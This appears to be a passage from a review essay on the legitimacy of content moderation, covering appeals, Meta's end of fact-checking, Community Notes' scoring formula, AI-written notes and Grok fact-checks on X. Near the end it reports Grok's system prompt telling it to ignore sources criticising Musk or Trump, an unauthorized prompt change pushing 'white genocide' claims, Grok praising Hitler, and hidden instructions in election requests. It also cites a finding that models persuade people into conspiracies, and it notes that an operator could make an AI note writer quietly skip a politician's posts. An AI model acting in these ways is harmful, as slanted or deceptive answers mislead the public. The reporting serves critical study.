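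A fluent explanation can raise trust in a bad decision as easily as in a good one, and users may not notice that a polite explanation fails to address their objection. Experiments that measure only trust can't detect this. Researchers would have to include wrong decisions and check whether the explanation helps users recognize them.

People also don't always agree with professional moderators. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, asked 863 registered users of an American comment platform to judge real comments containing violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or private information. Professionals and the platform's AI system had already moderated the same comments. Across 8,588 decisions, users would have published about two-thirds of the comments, and they agreed with the AI system more often than with the professionals.

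The comparison is loose because the AI system only sorted comments into those to publish and those to hold, while the professionals made the final decision to publish or block. Still, it suggests that the two strongest findings in this research can conflict. People say they prefer trained humans, but they also favor whoever decides as they would have. If a platform's professionals are stricter than its users, the second preference could lead users to favor the AI system.

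### Explanations and appeals

According to Tyler's account of fair procedure, people should accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they learn the reasons and can respond. Moderation experiments give this only limited support.

Gonçalves and colleagues compared three removal notices. The first said only that the post had broken the rules, the second added a link to the rules, and the third named the specific violation. Naming the violation made the process seem more transparent, but not fairer. Compared with the first notice, the link slightly lowered trust and the perceived fairness of the outcome, by a little over a quarter of a point, and the drop was largest when an algorithm had removed the post. Perhaps participants felt that the platform was leaving them to work out the reason themselves.

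With no explanation, participants rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human (4.90 versus 4.66). The difference disappeared once they knew the specific reason. Ordinary users do not seem to consider an algorithm more of a "black box" than an unseen employee, whose reasoning is just as hidden.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal against unfavorable moderation decisions in a large online experiment. None made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none gave users a greater feeling of control. In their appeals, people objected to the decision, but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, and a reviewer can't resolve those broader objections by looking at one post again.

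In one experiment, the option to appeal seems to have backfired. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports an experiment in which 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan evaluated decisions about morally, emotionally or politically charged content. Algorithms, human moderators, government agencies or civil society organizations made the decisions, and users could contest only some of them. In both countries, agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on how legitimate users found a decision. The decision-maker and the option to appeal had little effect on their own, with only marginal benefits in Indonesia.

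In combination, however, they mattered: legitimacy was highest when an algorithm made a decision that users agreed with and could contest. It dropped significantly when users could contest the algorithm's decision but disagreed with it. One possible explanation is that offering an appeal suggests the algorithm may be wrong, which confirms what these users already think. Local politics may also play a part. *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, an Oxford thesis on TikTok in the same two countries, argues that governments there politicize moderation while TikTok presents it as apolitical, so nobody is clearly accountable. Users there might reasonably doubt that an appeal would reach anyone willing to change the result.

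In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, the offer of human review made job seekers considerably more likely to choose a screening system. They were choosing a system before it had judged them, which may explain why the result seems to contradict these findings. People may value the chance to appeal before a decision and still get little comfort from it after losing.

Mentioning that a human is involved does not seem to be enough either. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) tested forms for reporting other users' posts. Among 2,936 participants, the average score for feeling that they had a say was 5.26 when the form named a human reviewer and 5.32 when it named a bot or no reviewer.

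People who have lost posts or accounts want more than an appeal button. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro et al., 2021) describes workshops in which members of communities with a history of moderation problems asked for representation, better communication and more compassion. Real appeals often fall far short of this. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people who had lost their accounts, and reports that transgender users and sex workers in particular faced serious barriers to getting them back.

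Appeals are still useful when they restore wrongly deleted accounts, whatever their effect on survey scores. The evidence only counts against offering appeals in the hope that they will make people more willing to accept decisions that are upheld.

### What a fair process can buy

All the experiments that measured agreement found that it mattered, and in Pan's it mattered about four times as much as the choice between experts and an algorithm. But aiming for popular decisions doesn't help operators with disputed posts. Suppose half of a platform's users strongly want a post removed and the other half strongly want it kept. By Pan's estimates, either decision would put one half about 3.7 points above a neutral user and the other half 3.7 points below, so the average would be the same.

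Moving the decision from an algorithm to an expert panel would add about 1.8 points both among users who get the decision they wanted and among those who don't. The gain is modest, but it is one of the few available to an operator whose users want opposite things.

In Martel's ratings, people who disliked the result on average "somewhat disagreed" with favorable statements about the algorithm and were close to neutral about the experts. Even experts who discussed the content were rated below "somewhat agree". A fair process can apparently turn mild rejection into neutrality, which may be enough for an operator if the alternative is a boycott. It does not persuade people that the decision was right, and the experiments on appeals suggest that some procedural improvements don't even achieve neutrality.

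Even this may be too optimistic for people who have lost a post or an account, since most participants were bystanders or were imagining their disagreement. The experiments also measured opinions, so they don't show whether a better process would lead people to follow the rules, complain less or stay on the platform.

The processes people prefer are also slow. Users publish billions of posts a day, and an expert panel could review only a tiny fraction of them. Pan and colleagues suggest that independent experts write the guidelines and hear the most controversial appeals, while Martel and colleagues suggest using the judgments of experts or well-designed lay juries to train and test algorithms. Neither experiment tested whether people see an algorithm as more legitimate when it follows experts' rules. Pan and colleagues expect experts to add less legitimacy when they are less involved in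 everyday decisions.

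## Labels on false claims and the dispute over fact-checkers

For about eight years, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, divided the work in the United States much as Pan and colleagues suggest. Outside fact-checkers judged whether posts were false, and Meta's software acted on their verdicts. Meta ended the program in 2025, saying the fact-checkers were biased. The two sides in that dispute disagreed about several things, and a more accurate fact-checker would have settled only one of them.

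### Meta's fact-checking program

Meta started its fact-checking program in 2016 and extended it to Instagram in 2019. More than 90 organizations took part, in over 60 languages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces broad changes to fact-checking, content moderation policies* (2025). Fact-checkers chose posts to investigate, published an article about each one and gave the post a rating such as "false" or "missing context". Meta then labeled the post, showed it to fewer people and did the same to any copies it found. Readers had to click through a warning to see some of the posts.

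The fact-checkers rated posts but could not remove them. Meta decided what to do with the ratings, and it chose to reduce the reach of posts rated false.

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the program would end in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta would instead adopt a version of Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate short corrections. PBS's *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with Community Notes* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying "We've seen this approach work on X." Meta also replaced the click-through warnings with labels.

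A Community Note does not limit how widely Meta shows a post, according to Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark*. When Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, it therefore changed both who judges a post and whether that judgment reduces the post's reach. Someone who welcomed the change may have distrusted the fact-checkers, or may have trusted them and objected only to the reduced reach.

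Free-speech groups took different views. The American group FIRE said the changes closely matched its own recommendations. The digital rights group EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta admitted its automated systems made many mistakes, but it listed fact-checking among the tools that platforms can use instead of censorship. Fact-checkers similarly said in their defense that they had added information to posts and never deleted posts.

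### The dispute in late 2026

Meta still works with fact-checkers in other countries but wants to stop. On September 9, 2026, it announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It hopes the notes will eventually make the fact-checking program there unnecessary, but gave no date. During the tests, the public cannot see the notes and the fact-checkers continue their work (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*). A network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organizations has asked Meta not to replace them.

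Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, also objected that notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The article comes from the news agency AFP, which takes part in Meta's fact-checking program and so has a stake in whether it continues.

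Governments can also push platforms to do more fact-checking. In August 2026, under pressure from the European Union, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check misinformation about the border at Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, after a surge there left nearly 100 people dead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*).

Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day with Community Notes as it did with fact-checks. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026), a former head of the International Fact-Checking Network, tested that defense by looking up Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent of them had a note. On X, the figure was 20.5 percent. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York.

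Both figures can be right, because volunteers may write many notes about posts that professionals would not have chosen. AFP's list reflects what fact-checkers consider important, so it is a hard test for anyone else. Meta replied that its program is young compared with X's. But the number of notes is a poor measure of success if the most harmful claims don't get one.

### Three reasons to disagree about removal

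The usual explanation for partisan conflict over false posts is that the parties disagree about what is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) call this the fact gap. Their paper, *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, adds two others. One is a preference gap, in which people agree that a post is false but disagree about whether a platform should remove it. The other is party promotion, the desire to keep falsehoods that help one's own party and remove those that hurt it.

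To separate the three, the researchers surveyed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each respondent saw two false headlines, one that favored their own party and one that favored the other. They told all respondents that fact-checkers had found both headlines false, which should have closed the fact gap. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
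|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove the headline | 69 | 34 |
| I would report the headline as harmful | 49 | 27 |
| Removing the headline is censorship | 29 | 65 |

Republicans' answers about removal did not depend on which party the headline favored. Democrats wanted to remove 75 percent of the false headlines that favored Republicans and 64 percent of those that favored their own party. Democrats thus showed some party promotion, but the 11-point difference is much smaller than the 41-point gap between Democrats and Republicans who saw headlines favoring the other party.

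The fact gap did not close completely. Respondents still rated a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and members of both parties were more likely to believe those that favored their own side. Appel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only people who agreed that a headline was inaccurate. Among them, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want the headline removed.

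If an AI system never made a mistake about which headlines were false, and everyone knew it, the fact gap would disappear. Most of the disagreement about removal in this survey would remain, because it concerns free speech. But the preference gap may not be permanent. Appel and colleagues point out that people may take their views on moderation from their party's leaders, and Democratic politicians have been the ones warning of censorship in other periods and on other issues.

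### A neutral rule with unequal results

Party promotion concerns which side people want a rule to affect. People may also suspect that the enforcer favors one side, and conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more often. In a 2024 paper, Mosleh, Rand and colleagues examined about 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. According to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, platforms did sanction pro-Trump conservatives more often than pro-Biden liberals, but the conservatives had also shared more links to low-quality websites. The difference in sharing held even when politically balanced groups, or only Republicans, judged the quality of the sites.

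Counting sanctions can't establish whether an enforcer is biased. In an invented example, a platform suspends anyone who shares more than ten links to low-quality sites in a month. Parties A and B each have 10,000 supporters there.

| | Supporters who break the rule | Share of them caught | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral enforcer, party A | 800 | 80 percent | 640 |
| Neutral enforcer, party B | 200 | 80 percent | 160 |
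| Biased enforcer, party A | 800 | 80 percent | 640 |
| Biased enforcer, party B | 800 | 20 percent | 160 |

In both cases the platform suspends four times as many supporters of party A. The neutral enforcer treats all rule-breakers alike, while the biased one ignores most of those in party B. Anyone who sees only the last column can't tell the two enforcers apart. They would also need to know how many people on each side broke the rule, measured by someone both sides trust. That is why it matters that Republicans' own judgments of the websites led to the same result.

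The finding shows that a neutral policy would have sanctioned conservatives more often, but it does not prove that every actual suspension was neutral. It also does not test the choice of rule, which can favor one side. A platform that punished insults instead of bad links might produce a different imbalance, and a conservative could fairly ask who decided that links mattered more. The dispute over Gmail's spam filter had the same structure.

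### What the public supports

Despite these disagreements, 80 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey cited by MIT Sloan said that platforms should try to reduce harmful misinformation, including 93 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans. A similar share supported warning labels from independent fact-checkers.

Many people even support removing false claims if the harm is serious enough. Kozyreva and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, gave 2,564 respondents descriptions of posts that denied an election result, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccination. The descriptions varied the person posting, whether they had posted such claims before and the harm that followed. Most respondents chose to remove the posts. Respondents were more willing to remove a post and suspend the account if the offense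 was repeated or the consequences were severe. The poster's political party and number of followers made little or no difference. Republican and Democratic respondents differed on all four topics.

In *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness* (2026), King, Phillips and Carley compare removal with milder measures. They showed each of 1,010 American social media users eight measures from a list of ten. Participants rated how much they supported each measure and how fair, effective and intrusive it seemed, on five-point scales.

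Perceived fairness mattered most for support. Each extra point of perceived fairness went with 0.58 points more support on average, with the other perceptions held constant. An extra point of perceived effectiveness went with 0.34 points more support, and an extra point of perceived intrusiveness with only 0.08 points less. For example, participants thought permanently banning repeat offenders would work fairly well, but most did not support it.

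The most popular of the ten measures were notifying users that they had posted misinformation and publicly labeling false posts with information from verified sources. Participants were less keen on removing posts or showing them to fewer people. The least popular by far was briefly delaying users who tried to share something they had barely looked at. Participants rated it the least fair, least effective and most intrusive. A delay censors nothing, but it interrupts everyone who shares in a hurry, including people whose posts are true.

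The participants came from Mechanical Turk and included twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so the exact levels of support may not hold for the whole country. As with Eriksson and colleagues' ratings, cause and effect are also uncertain, since people may call a measure fair because they already like it. Participants also decided for themselves what "fair" meant, so an operator cannot use the result to choose a procedure.

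Warning labels can also work on people who distrust fact-checkers. In experiments by Martel and Rand, fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27 percent and sharing by 25 percent. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, belief still fell by 13 percent and sharing by 17 percent. These people relied on the verdict to some extent without accepting the fact-checkers' authority.

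The more practical weakness of professional fact-checking is its speed. One of Meta's main partners could review only about 125 stories a month.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes was meant to solve both problems, distrust and lack of capacity, by giving the work to users. Twitter began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, before the company became X. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems. On X it works as follows:

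1. A volunteer writes a short note about a post, usually with a link to a source, and marks the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading".
2. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At this point the general public can't see it.
3. An algorithm calculates a score from all the ratings.
4. If the score is high enough, X shows the note under the post to everyone. If later ratings lower the score, the note can disappear again.

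An early version simply required 84 percent of a note's ratings to be "helpful". A large group of like-minded users could therefore push through a note that flattered their side. The current method, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*, favors notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

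Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u, and f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The note's score is i_n, the remaining helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint can explain. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, without data on which party a rater supports. On X, these viewpoints closely match political leanings.

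Suppose that 100 people rate two notes as helpful (1) or not helpful (0). Eighty of them lean left (f_u = −1) and twenty lean right (f_u = +1). Suppose also that all the raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), μ is 0.3, and a note needs a score of 0.4 to appear.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 0.200 |
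| Note B | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 | 0.575 |

The formula fits best when its prediction for each group equals that group's average rating. For note A, this gives two equations:

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1 (left-leaning raters)

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0 (right-leaning raters)

Adding them gives 0.6 + 2i_n = 1, so the score, i_n, is 0.2, and f_n is −0.5. The formula attributes most of note A's popularity to its appeal to the left. For note B the two averages are 0.75 and 1, which gives a score of 0.575 and an f_n of 0.125. Both notes have 80 helpful ratings, but only note B appears. In this simple case the score depends on the average of the two groups' approval rates, so the 80 people on the left have no more influence than the 20 on the right.

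The real system estimates all these quantities at once from millions of ratings. It also pulls scores toward zero when a note has few ratings, so in practice a note needs at least ten to appear.

This procedure closely resembles the politically balanced juries that Martel's participants rated above an algorithm. Its algorithm only combines people's judgments, and X publishes the code and data so that anyone can check the result. But the score measures agreement between opposing groups, not truth, so note A would stay hidden even if it correctly explained an election result that the right-leaning raters refused to believe.

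Opponents of a note can also organize against it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 followers of its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and about a day later the note had lost that status. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

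### The record of Community Notes

The notes that do appear have a good record. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), members of X's Community Notes team, summarize the outside research in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found that 97 percent were entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. A third found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete them.

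People also trust notes more than they trust a bare warning that a post is misleading. The researchers who found this attribute it to the notes' explanations, which are specific to each post. If they are right, people might trust a fact-checker's label just as much when it gives reasons, and Meta may have replaced its fact-checkers for an advantage that had little to do with who wrote the text.

Coverage is much worse. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 29,294 posts that X users had asked the chatbot Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok answered most of the requests. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6 percent of the posts, but only 3.3 percent had a note that the public could see. X never displays notes that confirm a post, though volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on these posts. The system therefore doesn't help a person whose true claim is widely doubted.

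The requirement for agreement probably makes coverage worst on the claims people disagree about most. Rand, who co-wrote the study on unequal sanctions, argues that partisan disagreement can keep helpful notes from ever appearing, and that platforms need professional fact-checkers for these cases. Using them would bring back the verdicts that many Republicans distrust, but without them the most divisive falsehoods will often have no label. A better algorithm or more volunteers would not remove this tradeoff.

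### Notes written by AI

AI can help with the shortage of notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X introduced this arrangement in September 2025, when it began letting outside developers connect AI writers to Community Notes.

Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these writers and report the results in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X told raters which notes came from AI. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters said the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources.

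X nevertheless displayed only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 versus 0.18.

This response is much more favorable than the one the "computer algorithm" got in Martel's survey, but the tasks differ. X's raters read a specific text with sources and could reject it, while Martel's participants only imagined a decision.

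In June 2026, X's own AI writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X displayed, according to Miller and colleagues. The number of notes displayed per day has risen by 86 percent since X opened the system to AI. Among posts with a displayed note, 30 percent had proposals only from human volunteers and 42 percent had proposals only from AI. X's team takes the lack of human proposals to mean that people were content with the AI's note, but some volunteers may also have stopped writing because an AI usually proposes a note first.

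Models make several judgments before human raters decide whether a note is displayed. One model predicts which posts could earn a displayed note, and two versions of Grok research and draft the text. Other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. Once people start rating a note, another model monitors the ratings and may delete the note after as few as three. These filters save volunteers' time and help explain how X's writer produced half of the displayed notes with only 22 percent of the ratings.

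They also train the system to please raters. Both studies of AI notes measure success mainly by raters' approval, which a persuasive but mistaken note could also win. Li and Bakker's AI note writer did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Independent accuracy checks would be most useful for topics where raters can't easily verify the sources.

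X promises that users, not the company or an AI, control which notes appear. That holds for each proposed note, but raters can't vote on notes that the filters discarded or posts that the first model skipped. An operator that wanted to protect a politician could have its writer overlook the politician's posts, and every displayed note would still have passed a fair vote. This is harder on X because volunteers can write about any post, and the company has published the writer's code, so outsiders can look for such a gap.

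## Fact-checks that users request from chatbots

X users who doubt a post can now reply to it, tag the chatbot Grok and ask "is this true?" instead of waiting for volunteers to write and rate a note. Grok replies publicly below the question, usually within a minute or so.

People ask chatbots for fact-checks so often that they can't simply be averse to AI verdicts on politics. Yet Martel's participants rated an algorithm barely above a coin flip, and few of AP-NORC's respondents had much confidence in information from AI. These findings are compatible if people can ask for a verdict without trusting it much, and can believe one without thinking the chatbot has any right to decide.

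### Who asks, and how often

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own account there. They counted 1,555,275 requests in the revised version from September 2026, which Wack and Warren cite. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

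In two studies of Grok, users often asked it to check claims, but more often asked for general information. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classified 17.8 percent of 169,137 requests from the spring of 2025 as attempts to verify something. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, put the share at 21.7 percent of 41,735 interactions from later that year.

Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8 percent of users had asked Grok only once, and concluded that many people try it but few use it intensively. That figure probably overstates how casual the use is, because the researchers sampled Grok's replies. Someone who asked every week could easily appear in the sample only once.

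According to Renault and colleagues, users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both chatbots were nonetheless more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Republicans may prefer Grok because of its reputation, because Elon Musk owns it, or because X promotes it more.

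Speed must be part of the reason people ask chatbots for fact-checks. Of the 968 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that eventually had a visible Community Note, only 55 had one before the first person asked Grok. The typical note appeared more than seven hours after that first question.

Some people may be asking Grok instead of taking part in Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected activity in the program without Grok. In the three months after Grok arrived on X, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. But the projection rests on only three months of earlier data, and other changes at X could have contributed to the decline. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more Grok requests were more or less likely to get a helpful note.

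### What the answers contain

In Wack and Warren's sample, users who asked Grok for a fact-check got a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts, and 51.4 percent of those verdicts were "true". When posts that received mixed answers or refusals are included, Grok rated 40.0 percent of all posts true and 37.9 percent false.

People who ask a chatbot for a fact-check choose the claim themselves, and about half the time the chatbot confirms the claim they doubted. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose claims that they suspect are false, so only 8 percent of verdicts across 39 organizations were "true". The public seems to expect chatbots to confirm about half of the claims they check. Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true" to fact-check requests, and the median answer was between 45 and 54 percent. A service that confirms as often as it debunks may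 seem less like a censor, although nobody has tested whether this makes people more willing to use it.

The 51.4 percent figure describes Grok's verdicts, not whether the posts were true. Wack and Warren checked the verdicts by giving Perplexity's model a sample of the same claims. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. This agreement makes it unlikely that Grok was answering at random, but two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

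On 188 posts, Renault and colleagues compared Grok-3, an earlier model, with three professional fact-checkers they had hired. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). The two rates are close partly because the professionals often disagreed, which suggests that many of the posts had no obvious verdict.

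Chatbots' accuracy also depends on how much reliable reporting already exists. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots and search engines with 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than the search engines. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about new claims just before it published its own findings, and found multiple errors, including some about images of the war with Iran. People who question a post within hours of its appearance often do so before fact-checkers have published their findings.

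Users can't easily spot such errors from the answers. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches", and about a tenth offered no evidence.

### Chatbots that lean left or right

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's fact-checks can persuade people who don't share its political leaning. The study used two chatbots built on the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and each was told to reflect its side's principles. Both had to cite fact-checking organizations where possible, and they began every answer with "true", "false" or "unverifiable".

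The 705 American participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, one after the other. In the second, 293 people chose one after seeing examples of the news outlets it relied on. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
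|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Most participants recognized which way a chatbot leaned politically, but this made little difference to how much it influenced them. One exception in the first study was that trust in true headlines that were politically distant from the participant rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant than if it seemed closer to the middle. For false headlines, a chatbot's perceived politics did not change its effect.

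Politics mattered much more when people chose a chatbot. In the second study, 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This resembles the split between Perplexity and Grok on X. People seem to prefer a fact-checker that shares their politics, but will often believe one from the other side if they end up using it.

Other experiments showed people AI fact-checks they had not requested, and the results conflict. A study in two countries, described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), found that AI fact-checks worked mostly for progressives. An LSE USAPP blog article (2025) about an experiment with fictional posts suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation. The studies measured different things, so neither result refutes the other, but it is risky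 to generalize from them about how one party responds to AI.

### When the chatbot is wrong

Participants in He and colleagues' study followed wrong verdicts too. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as it rose after a correct verdict. When a chatbot called a false headline true, trust rose, but by less than it fell after a correct verdict. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, even in true headlines, but its effect is less certain because it raised trust slightly in one of the two studies.

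No group rated the headlines a second time without talking to a chatbot, so the results for correct verdicts might only show that people judge better on a second look. The chatbots' errors help rule this out, because a second look would not make true headlines seem less trustworthy in exactly the cases where a chatbot had called them false. Participants may still have changed some ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

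However, the researchers did not choose which verdicts would be wrong. The chatbots probably made more mistakes on confusing headlines, where a careful reader might also have changed their mind. To measure how readily people follow an error, a study would have to assign wrong answers at random and tell participants the truth afterward.

The benefit of a chatbot therefore depends heavily on its accuracy. Using the first study's figures, suppose that a chatbot correctly labels 90 percent of true headlines and calls the other 10 percent false. The average change in trust is

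0.90 × 0.93 − 0.10 × 0.96 = 0.74

If a chatbot labels only half of true headlines correctly, the average change is about zero, because the harm from its errors cancels the benefit. The chatbots in the study labeled 80 to 91 percent of true headlines correctly.

The chatbots owed some of that accuracy to the human fact-checkers they had to cite. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had reviewed. It concludes that giving models a curated database of evidence is the most promising approach. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers because chatbots seem to do the same job, the chatbots may lose some of their best evidence.

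Chatbots can also mislead people deliberately if someone instructs them to. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models were as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. A user who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot has therefore learned little about whether it is honest, and an operator can't treat its persuasiveness as a sign that it deserves trust.

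### Grok's name and Grok's instructions

The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had no brand. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested what happens when people know which AI wrote a fact-check. Fact-checks from both Grok and Perplexity made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity.

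This result comes closest so far to testing whether people care who operates an AI. Participants in the other study could see a chatbot's political slant and mostly listened to it anyway, whereas Grok's name alone divided participants in this one. People associate the name with Musk and his politics, but also with Grok's own past behavior, so the experiment can't isolate suspicion of the operator.

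People had reason to be suspicious of Grok in 2025. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from its operator. In February, users discovered that this prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. xAI, the Musk company that develops Grok, blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization, and promised to publish its prompts. In July, after Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of established media, xAI told it to assume those media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public replies. xAI deleted posts, removed the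 line about political incorrectness and apologized. The company blamed a separate update that had made Grok imitate users' extremist posts.

These episodes differ from ordinary errors because a few lines of text changed Grok's answers for everyone at once. A person who had found Grok reliable in April could not have known in mid-May that its instructions were different. Publishing the prompts helps only if they are complete. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers who asked Grok to recommend candidates noticed that some requests contained extra instructions hidden from users.

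Prompts also give operators only limited control. Hvylya, summarizing an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, reports that Grok's answers kept converging with those of its competitors and with expert opinion, despite sustained efforts to steer it away from what Musk considers progressive bias. An operator can cause a scandal with one sentence in a prompt, but changing a model's answers on thousands of separate factual claims without making it worse at answering questions seems much harder.

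No study described here measured trust in Grok before and after these episodes, but the request counts at least show that people didn't stop asking. Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the requests containing phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026 and found 47,899, which implies about 240,000 a month. Renault and colleagues' count for 2025 works out at roughly 200,000 a month, even though it covers two chatbots and more ways of asking. The methods differ too much to prove that demand grew, but a collapse would be visible.

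However, continued use is weak evidence of trust. X had opened Grok to all its users in August 2025, and people who distrust Grok can still use it because it is convenient. Mei and colleagues collected their data after the July scandal and found users asking Grok why X had suspended it and whether political bias had contributed. Some tested its loyalty by asking whether Musk's jokes were funny.

### Asking for a verdict without accepting a judge

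Some people who request a fact-check don't want to know the answer. For example, some tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren had a language model classify the requests in their sample, and it labeled 24.4 percent of them as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Other users want a verdict from Grok only if it supports their side. Mei and colleagues sorted Grok's interactions by the role it played. It acted as an advocate for the user's side in 19.4 percent and as an arbiter of a disputed fact in 11.2 percent. One user repeatedly asked it for lists of ten anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, to use in an argument.

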